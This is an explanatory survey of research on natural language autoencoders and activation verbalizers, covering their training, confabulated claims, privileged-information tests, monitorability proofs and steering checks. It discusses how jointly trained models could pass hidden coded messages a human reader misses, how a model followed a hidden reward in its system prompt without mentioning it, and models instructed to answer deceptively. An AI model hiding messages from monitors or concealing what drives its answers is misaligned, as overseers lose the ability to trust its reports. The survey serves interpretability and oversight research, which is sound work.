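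Claude receives only the passage, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Reinforcement learning

The second stage needs no summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each receives a reward based on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it:

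reward = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

For the open models, training makes a description more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The table illustrates this with invented figures for an activation from the question about *Lolly Willowes*. The average error in this example is 0.45.

| Description | Squared error | Effect of training |
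|---|---|---|
| "A question about a 1920s English novel, with the author's first name next" | 0.30 | Much more likely |
| "A question about a novel by Virginia Woolf" | 0.40 | Slightly more likely |
| "A question about a book" | 0.50 | Slightly less likely |
| "A recipe for lemon cake" | 0.60 | Much less likely |

Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount, and the finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. As the FVE rose, the NLAs' texts also did better in tests of whether they revealed known properties of the input or the model's behaviour.

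One model's NLA can have a lower FVE than another's and still perform better. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests.

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed nearly the same method, using Qwen3-8B. The warm-up used LatentQA questions and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of summaries. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, which reached about 0.8. An activation rebuilt from its description could be matched to the original among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev nevertheless considers most of the descriptions guesses about the surrounding text, not good accounts of the activation.

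### Why the text need not be true

In the invented example, the false description that mentions Woolf earns a higher reward than the true but vague "A question about a book", perhaps because the name steers the reconstructor towards English novelists of the right period. The loss compares only activations, so a false description scores as well as a true one if both lead to the same reconstruction.

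*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests this by changing the summaries used in the warm start. When Claude had to write false statements about each passage instead, the resulting NLA for Qwen2.5 7B still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on normal summaries. Yet 99.3% of the claims from the NLA trained on false statements were implausible given the text.

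This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few accurate words may therefore account for much of a high FVE.

Training does remove text that is useless for reconstruction. In another experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence, then dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions had a length limit, and the sentence took up space without helping reconstruction because it was the same for every activation. Training can still leave in a false statement that varies with the activation.

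The loss can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) illustrates this with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and if it answers "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time. The average error is 2, the same as without the description, so the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing it.

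Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose "right". In three open models, Flow-NLA limited the growth of unsupported claims while keeping substantial gains in useful information. Lek and colleagues caution that it may still reward unsupported wording.

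### What keeps the text readable

The loss does not require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, which largely persists through reinforcement learning, and a penalty discourages large departures from the warm-start version. With these measures, the quality of the writing fell more slowly, but it still fell steadily during training.

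The verbalizer could also succeed by copying the original text, since the reconstructor could then recompute the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions quote some of the text verbatim, but do not consist mainly of quotes. The descriptions are under 500 tokens and many training passages are longer, so the verbalizer cannot always copy the whole passage.

### Tests for coded messages

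Even fluent text could contain a private code. The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could come to use a signal that a human reader would miss, such as paragraph order or the choice between two synonyms. The reader would then understand only part of what the text conveys to the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the wording or order of the descriptions by rewriting them before passing them to the reconstructor. If the information were encoded this way, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) should drop sharply.

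| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the points | Small drop |
| Paraphrasing | Small drop |
| Translating into French | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence, without contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summarising in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

The gap for the first three changes did not grow during training. The last two changes remove content, so the researchers expected a loss from them and do not take it as clear evidence of a code. They conclude there is little sign of hidden messages, but think much longer training would probably produce them.

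These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but weaker evidence against codes that use the content. If the verbalizer mentioned a white jacket whenever a text was informal, the mention would survive both paraphrase and translation, and the reconstructor could still learn that it signals informality. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that something similar might explain how an NLA with almost entirely implausible claims can reach a high FVE.

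### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what a person can inspect and in what they need beforehand.

| Method | Output | Question needed first? | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ranked tokens | No | None | Almost none |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked tokens | No | None | One calculation over 1,000 prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features | No | None for training, but each feature needs a label | Training a dictionary, then labelling it |
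| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Free text | A suitable prompt | None | No training |
| LatentQA | Answers | Yes | 16,732 examples | Training one copy of the model |
| Activation oracle | Answers | Yes | About a million examples, some needing no labels | 10 to 90 GPU-hours in two open models |
| NLA | Free text | No | Summaries for the warm start | Hundreds of GPU-hours |

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning that raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates roughly 500 tokens of text per activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. Probes and sparse autoencoders use little enough compute that they might be able to monitor a model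 continuously.

The simpler tools are also less able to add information that isn't in the activation. A lens or a sparse autoencoder performs a fixed and fairly simple calculation, whereas a verbalizer has all the knowledge and reasoning ability of a language model. But a verbalizer may detect information that the activation stores in a form linear methods miss.

Researchers can also combine the approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLA verbalizers further to answer questions, and these did better than a model trained on question-answering from the start. But a model first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens often did about as well with less computation. Chalnev recommends that auditors who already know what to ask train a probe instead of reading a description, because so much information is lost when an activation is turned into text.

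## Do the words report what the model knows?

Verbalizers often do not report what the target model knows. They tend to get the topic of a text right and its details wrong, and their statements about facts can come from their own knowledge instead of the target model's. An auditor wants privileged information, which can be obtained from the model's internals but not from its input or its answers. Researchers first evaluated verbalizers with tests that did not require such information.

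### Answering without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of these tests with a simple control. The test asks for facts in six categories, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States. The verbalizer receives the target model's activations and a question about the currency, and its answer counts as correct if "dollar" appears in the first 20 tokens. In the control, the same language model receives the text and the question, but no activations.

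They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations it produced, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the rebuilt text. The table shows average accuracy over the six categories with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer.

| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 0.64 |
| All activations from one layer (LatentQA) | 0.64 |
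| Text rebuilt from all activations of one layer | 0.64 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 |

With Ministral 8B, the original text scored 0.68, higher than the verbalizers LatentQA (0.61) and Patchscopes (0.27). LatentQA had a significant advantage in a few categories. With Llama, it named the right sport for 84% of athletes, compared with 76% from the text alone, but it did worse at naming the country a dish comes from.

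The verbalizers may still have used the activations. LatentQA may have recovered the words "United States" from them and then supplied "dollar" itself, which the rebuilt texts show is possible. It would get the same score if the target model had retrieved "dollar" and LatentQA had read it from the activations. A test that can be answered from the text alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

### People who do not exist

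To separate them, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model knew and the verbalizer did not. They invented people with six attributes each, including a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite board game, and trained the target model on biographies of and interviews with these people. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes suit the person's name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the people and the attributes are invented, so no other model could guess them.

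The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for verbalizers that had never seen the biographies. "Text only" is an ordinary model that receives the question without activations.

| Version of PersonaQA | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

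LatentQA got 72% of countries correct on the first version, but the shuffled version suggests that it may have been guessing from people's names. If the target model has learned that a woman named Giulia Rossi comes from Japan, a verbalizer that guesses from the name will say Italy, which was correct before the shuffling. When the verbalizers read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes got most of its 0.12 from favourite sports and board games, where there are few likely answers. It also produces one output per layer, and any of these can count as correct.

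The researchers then changed which of the two models knew the invented facts. They used 200 people and at most ten possible values per attribute, so random guessing would score about 0.10 or somewhat more.

| Who had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Target only (earlier version, more possible values) | 0 | 0 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

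In the last row, both methods did about as well as when the target model had learned the facts, although here it had learned nothing about these people. A faithful verbalizer would have scored no better than chance. The verbalizer apparently identified the name from the activations and answered with facts it had learned itself.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because the attributes may not have been easy to read from those activations. A linear probe trained on the 200-person version averaged only 0.25 accuracy on new people. The verbalizers also read only the first 15 layers, although the researchers found in early experiments that reading all layers made performance worse. The evidence that verbalizers add their own knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that they miss the target model's knowledge.

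Li and colleagues note that they relied mainly on question answering and on models of about 8 billion parameters, and that larger models might behave differently. They still consider verbalization promising and suggest testing it on questions that the verbalizer and the target model answer differently, to see whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. Their experiments did not include activation oracles or natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

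*Models are blind outside the J-space* describes a related control for an NLA. The target model always processed the same neutral text, but in some runs the experimenters added a vector for a concept such as France to its activations. The NLA named the added concept in 46% of these runs and never named it in the runs without the addition. It still described France when its prompt falsely stated that the vector stood for "ocean". Since the text was identical, the NLA must have obtained the concept from the activation. The concept is privileged information in a limited sense, because the experimenters added it themselves. The verbalizer also had its own knowledge of France, so this control doesn't test whether it can report knowledge that only the target model has.

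### How often are an NLA's claims true?

Many of an NLA's claims are about the text the target model has just processed, so anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages, then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge each one.

| Type of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
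| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. One description named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned it. Such errors are hard to notice because they fit the topic. A reader who assumed that every named person or source appeared in the text would be wrong most of the time.

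The reconstructor, the second model in an NLA, could help check whether a claim reflects something in the activation. If it does, deleting the claim should make the rebuilt activation less accurate. On average, deleting true claims reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims reduced it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual passages were so noisy that the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

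Repetition may be more useful in practice. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true, which supports their approach of looking for recurring themes. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. The verbalizer could make the same mistake several times.

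All of these figures concern claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no comparable figures for claims about the model's reasoning, the claims auditors care about most. Claims about reasoning could be more or less accurate than claims about the input.

### Rebuilding activations from false descriptions

With more training, the Claude NLAs' reconstruction improved, but their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The previous section's experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, which compared false and normal summaries in the warm start, separates accuracy from reconstruction even more clearly.

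In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judged whether each was plausible given the text. The table shows these results next to the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
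| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction but left a tenfold gap in plausibility. It also made the normal NLA less plausible than it was at the start.

One test passage was about exercise routines and broke off at the fragment "exer". The NLA with the false start wrongly described the passage as being about a book. The normal NLA correctly identified the subject as exercise but added elderly and disabled people who weren't in the text. Both correctly reported that the text ended in "exer".

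The researchers propose two causes. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few accurate words about the last token. Earlier work found that removing the paragraph about the last token from a description ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affects it.

The second is that the false statements act as signals, like the white jacket in the previous section. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. A reconstructor that has seen many such inventions could learn that this sort of claim usually goes with passages about folk crafts, but a human reader would be misinformed.

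Both causes could operate at once, but the effect of removing that one paragraph gives the first more direct support.

The low percentages may not hold for larger models. The experiment used a fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produces true claims much more often, although its FVE is only 0.61. But the judges and the definitions of a claim differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

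### Why a reconstruction score cannot certify the words

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that this gap between reconstruction and meaning can be as wide as possible. The proof uses relabelling. Suppose an NLA describes only two activations, one from a question about a novel and one from a question about a cake. We can make a second NLA by swapping the two descriptions and training the reconstructor to match.

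| Activation comes from | First NLA writes | Second NLA writes | Both rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about a novel | "A novel" | "A recipe" | The novel activation |
| A question about a cake | "A recipe" | "A novel" | The cake activation |

Both NLAs rebuild every activation perfectly, so both have an FVE of 1. But readers always get the topic right from the first NLA's descriptions and always get it wrong from the second's.

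The general argument has the same form. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *σ* any one-to-one replacement of texts by other texts. The relabelled NLA applies *σ* after the verbalizer and undoes it before the reconstructor. Because the two steps cancel,

*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

for every activation *h*. Any score that depends only on how well the activation is rebuilt is therefore identical for the two NLAs, whatever the words mean to a person. No FVE, however high, can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly.

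The proof doesn't show how often training produces such an NLA. The warm start and the penalty on departing from it make a complete swap of meanings very unlikely. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may go together among the NLAs that training produces. Still, the proof means that researchers have to measure readability separately.

A second result concerns where a description could be useful at all. Let *Y* be a fact that the conversation settles, *T* the transcript of that conversation, *h* one activation and *Z* the description of it. Writing *I*(*Y*; ·) for the amount of information something carries about *Y*,

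*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *T*).

When the transcript settles a fact, an ideal reader could do no better with a description of the activation than with the transcript. The activation can add information only about facts the transcript doesn't settle, such as why the model chose its answer. It can do so because it depends on the model's weights as well as on the text.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

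Denamganaï then measured how much a reader learns from NLA descriptions, using real conversations and the published NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for. It then made up to eight false versions of that account by changing one or two claims, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The judge, a different model called DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted it best.

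A judge can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because the rivals were all made from it and may share telltale changes. To correct for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description taken from a different conversation. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description covers:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description).

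The judge ranked the true account above 61.5% of its rivals when given Qwen's descriptions, and above 56.3% when given descriptions from other conversations. The gain is 5.2 percentage points out of a possible 43.7, or about 12%. The table shows the gains when the line-up contained the original true account and when it contained a reworded version.

| What the judge read | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded |
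|---|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen | 12% | 12.5% |
| NLA description, Gemma | 26% | 25% |
| Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The descriptions were much more useful for an easier task, in which the wrong accounts came from other conversations. The judge reading Qwen's descriptions ranked the right account above 86% of the wrong ones, compared with about half for guessing. A reader can therefore usually match a description to its conversation, but can seldom use it to tell which of two similar statements about that conversation is true. This fits the Claude results, in which themes were right far more often than details.

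The verbalizer may have done poorly partly because each description covered a single token, and one activation may not preserve every detail of a conversation. A linear probe used to recover the content of the conversation from the same activation gained only 17% with the original wording and 5% with the reworded version. An auditor would normally read descriptions of many tokens and might do better, but Denamganaï did not test this.

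The other methods did not close the gap. For Gemma, using an activation oracle's answer instead of the NLA's description gave a gain of 19%, and using lists of tokens from the logit lens gave at most 7%. The comparison put the oracle at a disadvantage because it received only the request "Describe this text." and an activation from a layer it had not been trained on.

Coded messages between the verbalizer and reconstructor do not explain the poor results either. Denamganaï replaced the language-model judge with reconstructors to compare the descriptions with the candidate accounts. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's reconstructor had a 12-percentage-point advantage on descriptions from its own NLA, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

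### What happens between the question and the answer

The line-ups concern facts that anyone can find in the transcript without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore added a test about the model's own processing. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts included a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. The question was whether the hint had caused the model's choice.

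In one example, the correct answer is A, but Qwen chooses B when there is no hint. Given a hint that the professor favours D, Qwen switches to D, so the hint caused the answer. If the hint is that the professor favours B, Qwen stays with B, so the hint made no difference. The two transcripts look alike, since each contains a hint followed by the suggested letter. Telling them apart requires the run without the hint, which the judge did not see.

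A linear probe could partly distinguish the two cases from the activation just before the answer. Its AUC on the two question sets was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. The NLA descriptions of the same activations did not mention a hint in any of the 465 cases for Qwen or 630 for Gemma. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due.

The probe's result needs careful interpretation because, in this design, a hint that changes the answer always points to a wrong option, while a hint that agrees with the model often points to the right one. A method with the correct answers but no information about the model could therefore reach an AUC of 0.82 on one question set. This shortcut fails on questions where both hints pointed to wrong options, and the probe for Qwen still reached 0.84 on those, although there were few of them and the confidence interval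 ran from 0.67 to 0.96. On the same kind of question, no automated reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%.

The comparison also favours the probe, because Denamganaï trained it on labelled examples of this exact distinction and chose the token where it worked best, whereas the NLA was given no instruction to mention the hint. If the hint's influence accounts for only a small part of the activation, omitting it from the description barely worsens the reconstruction. The hint might have appeared in descriptions of other tokens.

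A related experiment in jaisood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* suggests that NLAs can describe an influence on the model without indicating whether it changed the outcome. An auditor who read that a model was considering a professor's opinion could not conclude that the opinion had decided the answer.

NLAs do better on another kind of processing in WorkspaceBench, an evaluation by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). As Denamganaï describes it, the evaluation tests whether methods can find the intermediate steps of a computation in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers call the place where the model holds these steps its global workspace. For example, when the model completes "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" with "Fe", the intermediate step is "iron". The test uses only questions that the model usually answers correctly without written reasoning,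 and neither the prompt nor the continuation names the intermediate step.

NLAs found much of this content, but nearly every description also contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues conclude that readers should have little confidence in the claims they cannot check. The NLAs' successes should also be checked against the control that Li and colleagues introduced, because a verbalizer that recovers only "atomic number 26" from the activation can supply "iron" from its own knowledge. A language model that saw only the prompt performed competitively on this test.

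A description with false claims can still be useful if its true claims are the ones that matter, so Denamganaï scores what a reader can do with a description instead of counting its errors. The two approaches agree fairly well here, since descriptions with many wrong details gave readers little help with details.

Other ways of putting a model's state into words have their own problems. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compares three methods of checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Asking the model directly sometimes fails because the model does not recognise the situation. A verbalizer that answers questions about activations may base its answer on the wrong source, and an NLA's description sometimes contains no evidence either way. Disagreement between the methods is a useful warning, but the comparison gives no reason to treat any one of them as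 correct.

### Do larger models or other methods help?

Larger models might make better verbalizers. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims than the one for Qwen2.5 7B, and Gemma's descriptions helped the judge about twice as much as Qwen's in the line-up test. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models, training data and judges differed. Even Gemma's descriptions helped the judge only about a quarter as much as the transcript did. A larger verbalizer has also learned more facts that it could mistakenly attribute to the target model.

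Another approach is to separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* proposes a method called AVPO, which works in two stages:

1. One model turns the activation back into text without seeing any question.
2. A second model answers questions from that text alone, without access to the activation or the original text.

A person can inspect the rebuilt text between the two stages. Suppose it reads "Who wrote the novel *Lolly Willowes*?" and the second model answers "Sylvia Townsend Warner". The name is not in the rebuilt text, so it must have come from the second model. If a verbalizer answered directly, nobody could tell whether it had supplied the name itself.

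Ordinary training for the first stage treats every word as equally important, so the model could reconstruct a text about an awards ceremony as "an award ceremony was held", or give the wrong host and date. To discourage this, the researchers sampled eight reconstructions of each text and scored each one on whether it supported the right answer to a question about the general meaning, whether it supported the right answer to a question about a detail, and whether it kept the original names and numbers. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring versions.

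The score for names and numbers penalises both omissions and inventions. Suppose the original contains four names and numbers, and the reconstruction contains three, of which two are correct. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. The score, called F1, is

2 × (2/3 × 2/4) / (2/3 + 2/4) ≈ 0.57.

Adding another invented name would lower it to 0.50.

The researchers compared AVPO with several verbalizers on texts of at most 64 tokens. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for questions about activations from Llama 3.1 8B. UAV is a verbalizer that uses a trained adapter to convert activations into a form another model can read.

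| Method | General meaning | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SelfIE | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Activation oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| UAV | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| AVPO after four rounds, using Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.62 |

AVPO's whole advantage comes from preference training, since the method did slightly worse than UAV before it. In the last row, a small model from one family read the activations of a larger model from another. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored only between 0 and 0.20 on the six categories of facts. Cross-family reading therefore seems to depend on how researchers connect the two models. In a separate test on clinical summaries, AVPO invented patients' names far less often than verbalizers trained on questions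 did.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. Qwen3-32B supplied both the rewards during training and the scores in the main comparison, so AVPO could have learned to write texts that Qwen3-32B in particular scores highly. The rebuilt texts also became more repetitive. After four rounds with Qwen3-4B, repetitions made up at least half of the four-word sequences in 37% of outputs, up from under 2% before preference training. The table does not include an NLA.

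AVPO also has a narrower goal than the other methods. Its rewards and scores measure how well the model's input text can be recovered, and an auditor usually has that text already. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave out anything the model inferred or recalled while processing the text. AVPO can therefore reduce invented details without showing whether an activation contains knowledge absent from the input.

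## How can a reading be tested against the model itself?

A person can test a reading by changing the model's activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the reading implies. They can also compare the reading with one from a different method, look for a cause in the training data, or vary the situation and check whether the reading varies with it. Good reconstruction cannot replace these tests, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

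Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied all four tests to descriptions from their NLAs.

### Editing a rhyme

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

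To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The NLA's reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The difference between these, Δ, is a direction that leads from the rabbit version to the mouse version. The researchers added it to the model's own activation *h*, at the line break only:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖.

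Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. The formula is the one activation oracles use to insert an activation, except that a factor *α* sets the strength of the change relative to the length of *h*.

At steering strengths of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were muddled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

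A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. A failed intervention therefore doesn't show that the reading was wrong.

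When the steering works, it supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The invented phrase about a white jacket appears in both versions of the description, so its contribution should largely cancel out of Δ. A simpler explanation for the success is that the reconstructor may turn the word "mouse" into a vector that makes the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

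### Changing a reward into a penalty

A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions to the model, included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention that even numbers were rewarded.

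Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of one token at the end of the formula, then steered the model at that token with the average difference this made. The model gave odd answers more often than it did with a random control vector, and every answer was still a number. Making the word "penalty" more likely cannot by itself explain a switch from even to odd numbers, so the edit probably changed something the model uses to choose its answer.

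It is less clear what the edit changed. The vector might have made the model generally more obedient to the user, without changing what it represented about even numbers. A further test could reward odd numbers while the user still asks for an odd number, and make the same edit. If the edit turns the reward into a penalty, the model should switch to even numbers, but if it only increases obedience, the answers should stay odd.

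The behaviour itself was also fragile. The share of even answers depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

### Ruling out simpler effects of steering

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, independently tested similar edits using an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a model that often expresses doubt about its work while solving mathematics problems. The last paragraph of a description predicts the coming text, and Vitenko replaced it with a prediction of either doubt or continued calculation. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with doubt after one such edit.

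| Vector added at a paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits worked in the expected direction where there was room for change, while the random vector had little effect. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. Without a control at the same strength, this disruption could be mistaken for a successful test.

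Promoting a word could still explain much of this result, because Vitenko detected doubt by looking for words such as "Wait". The first edit contained "Wait" and the second contained "Therefore". A further experiment suggests that the continuation edit does more than change words. Vitenko averaged 35 of these edits into one direction and compared it with a direction calculated directly from activations. Both directions removed about 90% of the detected doubt, but the one from the edits shortened the model's median reasoning by 55%, compared with 27% for the other.

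Vitenko did not test whether a generic text written by hand would steer the model equally well. If so, a successful edit would show only that the reconstructor can turn text into effective vectors, not that the verbalizer read the activation correctly.

In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found a direction that distinguishes when the model is about to refuse from when it is about to answer wrongly. Adding this direction to the model's activations on 30 questions it had answered wrongly made 97% of the new answers open like a refusal, usually with "As", but only 30% were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction therefore seems to select the first word, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

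*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much more steering raises the probability of correct tokens than of random ones, to control for steering that makes words more likely in general. Experimenters can also steer along a vector at right angles to the one they are testing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), such vectors flipped a non-negligible share of answers, but fewer than the probe's direction did.

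### When a readable fact has no effect

The same kind of intervention can test a linear probe, but the direction that best reveals a fact is not always the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why, using a standard type of probe with the weights

*w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two groups, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. Suppose that true statements average (2, 0) and false ones (0, 0), so that Δμ is (2, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The weights are then proportional to (1, −0.8). The second number has the same average in both groups, but subtracting some of it cancels noise in the first. Steering along (1, −0.8) would therefore change a number that does not normally differ between true and false statements.

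Some truth directions affect what a model writes. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering switched almost all true-or-false labels in every model except Qwen, at the layer and strength that worked best. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a smaller effect in Qwen2-7B, a 9.1-percentage-point difference between steering strongly in one direction and in the opposite one. Random vectors and vectors at right angles to the truth direction had no significant effect.

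An intervention can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high for both a truth probe and the model's own choice, 90 of 800 answers flipped, 86 of them from True to False. They had told the model to answer deceptively, so 40% of its answers were correct before the removal, and 33% were correct after it. The features influenced the answers, but removing them did not restore honesty. Kazei also steered a model along a direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct. Steering had similar effects in both directions, and there was no sign that it added knowledge. This makes sense because a correct answer requires a particular fact, which a general direction for correctness does not contain.

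*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a direction that distinguishes true from false statements across many subjects. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along it made the model slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones. Steering along directions specific to one subject helped on average, but it multiplied the odds of the right answer by only about 1.05 and mostly strengthened preferences that were already correct.

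The clearest failure comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous cases, although a probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Raising the activity of 20 sparse-autoencoder features associated with danger corrected none of the 79 missed cases and disrupted none of the 65 correct ones. The best steering vector corrected 19 of the missed cases and disrupted 4 correct ones.

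This result may exaggerate the gap between knowledge and behaviour. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients' messages. A classifier that recognised only a case's source would have an AUC of 0.83. The feature intervention may also have been too weak to be a fair test, since raising random features changed nothing either.

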